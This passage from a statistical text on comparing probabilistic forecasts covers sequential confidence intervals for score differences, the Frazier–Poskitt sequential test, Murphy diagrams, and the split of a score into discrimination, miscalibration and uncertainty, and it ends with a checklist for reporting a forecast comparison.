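d̄ ± (1/t) √[(c²t + ρ) log((c²t + ρ)/(ρα²))]

where ρ is a positive constant chosen in advance. For Brier scores c = 1, so with ρ = 100 and α = 0.05 the interval after 1,000 forecasts is d̄ ± 0.096. A similar interval that is valid only at one time fixed in advance is d̄ ± 0.086, so continuous checking costs little. Both are wide because they allow for the largest possible variance. The main method in the paper uses the observed variance instead and usually gives narrower intervals.

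Choe and Ramdas applied their method to forecasts of 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. By the Brier score, Las Vegas betting odds did better on average than the forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight, but the confidence sequence needed roughly 10,000 games to show this clearly.

The main results require bounded scores, so they apply to the Brier score but not the log score, and to the CRPS only if the outcomes have known limits. For unbounded scores, Choe and Ramdas offer an approximate method for large samples. Their null hypothesis concerns the average difference in scores, whereas the null hypothesis in an earlier sequential test by Henzi and Ziegel is that one forecaster is at least as good at every point in time. Rejecting that earlier hypothesis shows only that the other forecaster was better at some point in time, which is usually to be expected.

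Frazier and Poskitt propose a different procedure for choosing between a challenger A and a benchmark B. It builds on

Cₙ = exp(ω Σ dₜ)

where ω is a positive scale. The user selects A if Cₙ rises above an upper boundary k, selects B if it falls below a lower one, and otherwise waits for more data. With the log score and ω = 1, Cₙ is a likelihood ratio and the procedure is Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s. If the benchmark is better in the sense that E[exp(ωdₜ)] ≤ 1 at every step, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever wrongly selecting the challenger to 1/k.

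In their experiments, Frazier and Poskitt averaged versions of Cₙ over time and over ω = ¼, ½ and 1. They aimed for an error rate of at most 11%, for which their formula gives k = 9. However, they report using about 11.11, which would limit the rate to 9%. The table shows how often each test selected the challenger in 1,000 simulated datasets.

| Models compared | Score | Better model | Sequential test | Diebold–Mariano test |
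|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk and autoregression | Squared error | Benchmark | 1% | 0.3% |
| Random walk and autoregression | Squared error | Challenger | 95% | 81% |
| Two nearly equivalent models | Log score | Benchmark | 5% | 0.1% |
| Two nearly equivalent models | Log score | Challenger | 0.1% | 20% |
| Equal and optimised pool weights | Squared error | Benchmark | 5% | 2% |
| Equal and optimised pool weights | Squared error | Challenger | 47% | 46% |

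The sequential test did well in the first comparison even though it used only the last 100 forecasts, while the Diebold–Mariano test used all 500. Frazier and Poskitt count the 20% in the fourth row against the Diebold–Mariano test because the two models forecast almost equally well. But the challenger was slightly better there, so selecting it was not clearly a mistake.

A bigger concern is that E[exp(ωdₜ)] ≤ 1 is a stronger condition than E[dₜ] ≤ 0. If the differences are independent and normal with mean −0.05 and standard deviation 1, the benchmark is better on average, but the condition holds only for ω up to 0.1, which is below all three values in the experiments. With the log score and ω = 1, the condition fails whenever mixing a small share of the challenger into the benchmark would improve the forecast. This is common when both models are wrong. The procedure can then select a challenger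 with a worse average score more often than the stated error rate. For two wrong models and a bounded score, Choe and Ramdas's method is safer.

### Murphy diagrams

If the user's loss function is uncertain, a single average score may hide important differences between forecasts. A Murphy diagram plots performance at every decision threshold. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* for forecasts of probabilities, quantiles and means.

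For a yes-or-no event, the diagram plots the average threshold score S_c against c. Every proper rule for such an event is a mixture of these scores. So if one forecast's expected curve is at least as high as another's at every threshold, the first forecast does at least as well under every proper rule and is said to dominate the second.

Quantile forecasts work in the same way. For a forecast x of the quantile at level τ, the score at outcome threshold θ is

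- −τ if x ≤ θ < y
- −(1 − τ) if y ≤ θ < x
- 0 otherwise.

The baker in the earlier example needs the quantile at τ = 0.75. Each θ represents the decision whether to bake another loaf after the first θ. If demand is 110, a forecast of 100 loses 0.75 on each of the ten loaves the baker is short, and a forecast of 120 loses 0.25 on each of the ten surplus loaves. The totals, −7.5 and −2.5, are the ordinary quantile scores. A diagram averages these losses at each θ over many days, which shows whether a forecast fails on quiet days or busy ones.

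For forecasts of the mean, the score is −|y − θ| if θ lies between x and y, and zero otherwise. This is the loss of an investor who can pay θ for an asset that turns out to be worth y, and who buys if the forecast x is above θ.

One forecast can dominate another even if both are imperfect. In an example from Ehm and colleagues, the outcome's mean μ varies from case to case around zero. One forecaster always states a mean of 0, and another knows μ but states −μ. Zero lies between μ and −μ, so the first forecast is closer to the true mean and scores better under every scoring function that is strictly consistent for the mean.

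No single curve covers every proper rule for a full distribution, so the user can draw separate diagrams for several events, such as wind speeds above 10, 15 and 20 metres per second, or for several quantile levels. *Murphy Diagrams* (2017) extends the method to expected shortfall.

When the curves cross, the ranking depends on the weight given to each threshold. The report should state where each forecast does better and by how much, and which users have thresholds in each range. In the earlier example with two groups of cases, B does better at some very low thresholds, A does better at some just above 0.5, and the two tie elsewhere. If all of a user's plausible thresholds lie on one side of the crossing, the user can choose the forecast that does better there. A user with plausible thresholds on both sides has to weight them or use different forecasts for different decisions.

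A plot of the difference between the curves should include confidence bands, because curves can cross by chance. Ehm and colleagues draw 95% bands separately for each threshold. Even if two forecasts are equally good, the difference may fall outside these bands at some thresholds, so an isolated case is weak evidence that one forecast is better.

### Why a forecast loses

An average score combines several qualities, which a decomposition can separate. With higher scores better, the version that Waghmare and Ziegel describe becomes

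average score = discrimination − miscalibration − uncertainty

The analyst calculates the terms by grouping cases with the same forecast and finding how often the event occurred in each group. Miscalibration is the average divergence between the forecasts and these frequencies. Discrimination is the average divergence between the overall frequency and the group frequencies, so it measures how well the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes, so it is the same for every set of forecasts being compared.

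Suppose two forecasters each divide the same 200 cases into two groups of 100, and the event occurs in 90 cases.

- A states 0.98 for one group, where the event occurs 70 times, and 0.02 for the other, where it occurs 20 times.
- B states 0.55 and 0.35, and the event occurs 55 and 35 times.

| | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0625 | 0.0554 | 0.2475 | −0.2404 |
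| B | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.2475 | −0.2375 |
| A after recalibration | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.2475 | −0.1850 |

B scores better only because A is overconfident. A's forecasts contain much more useful information, and they would score clearly better than B's if 0.98 were replaced with 0.70 and 0.02 with 0.20. When miscalibration is high, the forecaster therefore needs to recalibrate, use a more suitable model or fit with a different rule. Recalibration won't fix low discrimination, which requires better predictors.

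The corrected score is optimistic because it uses the same outcomes to correct and to evaluate the forecast, so the forecaster should estimate the correction on earlier data. The groups must also be large enough, because if every case has its own group, each group's frequency is 0 or 1 and any forecast appears to discriminate perfectly. Forecasts with many distinct values therefore need wider groups or a smooth calibration curve.

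Scores from different periods or places are hard to compare because the uncertainty term can differ between them. A forecaster in a desert can get an excellent Brier score for rain by always giving a probability near zero.

### What to report

A report on a forecast comparison should include:

1. The main rule, the reason for choosing it, and confirmation that the choice came before the results. If the rule has a region, weight or cost ratio, the report should state that too.
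2. The log score alongside the main rule, or a note that a forecast has no usable density. A large loss in log score warns other users that the forecast may not suit them.
3. The average difference in score with a confidence interval, the number of cases, and the treatment of serial dependence. If anyone checked the results along the way, the interval should come from a sequential method.
4. How the ranking changes under other reasonable rules. For events and quantiles, a Murphy diagram shows this directly. For full distributions, the report can give the CRPS and a rule for each tail.
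5. The method of computing scores from simulated draws, the number of draws, and how much the scores vary between runs.
6. Miscalibration and discrimination for each forecast, so that the losing forecaster knows what to improve.
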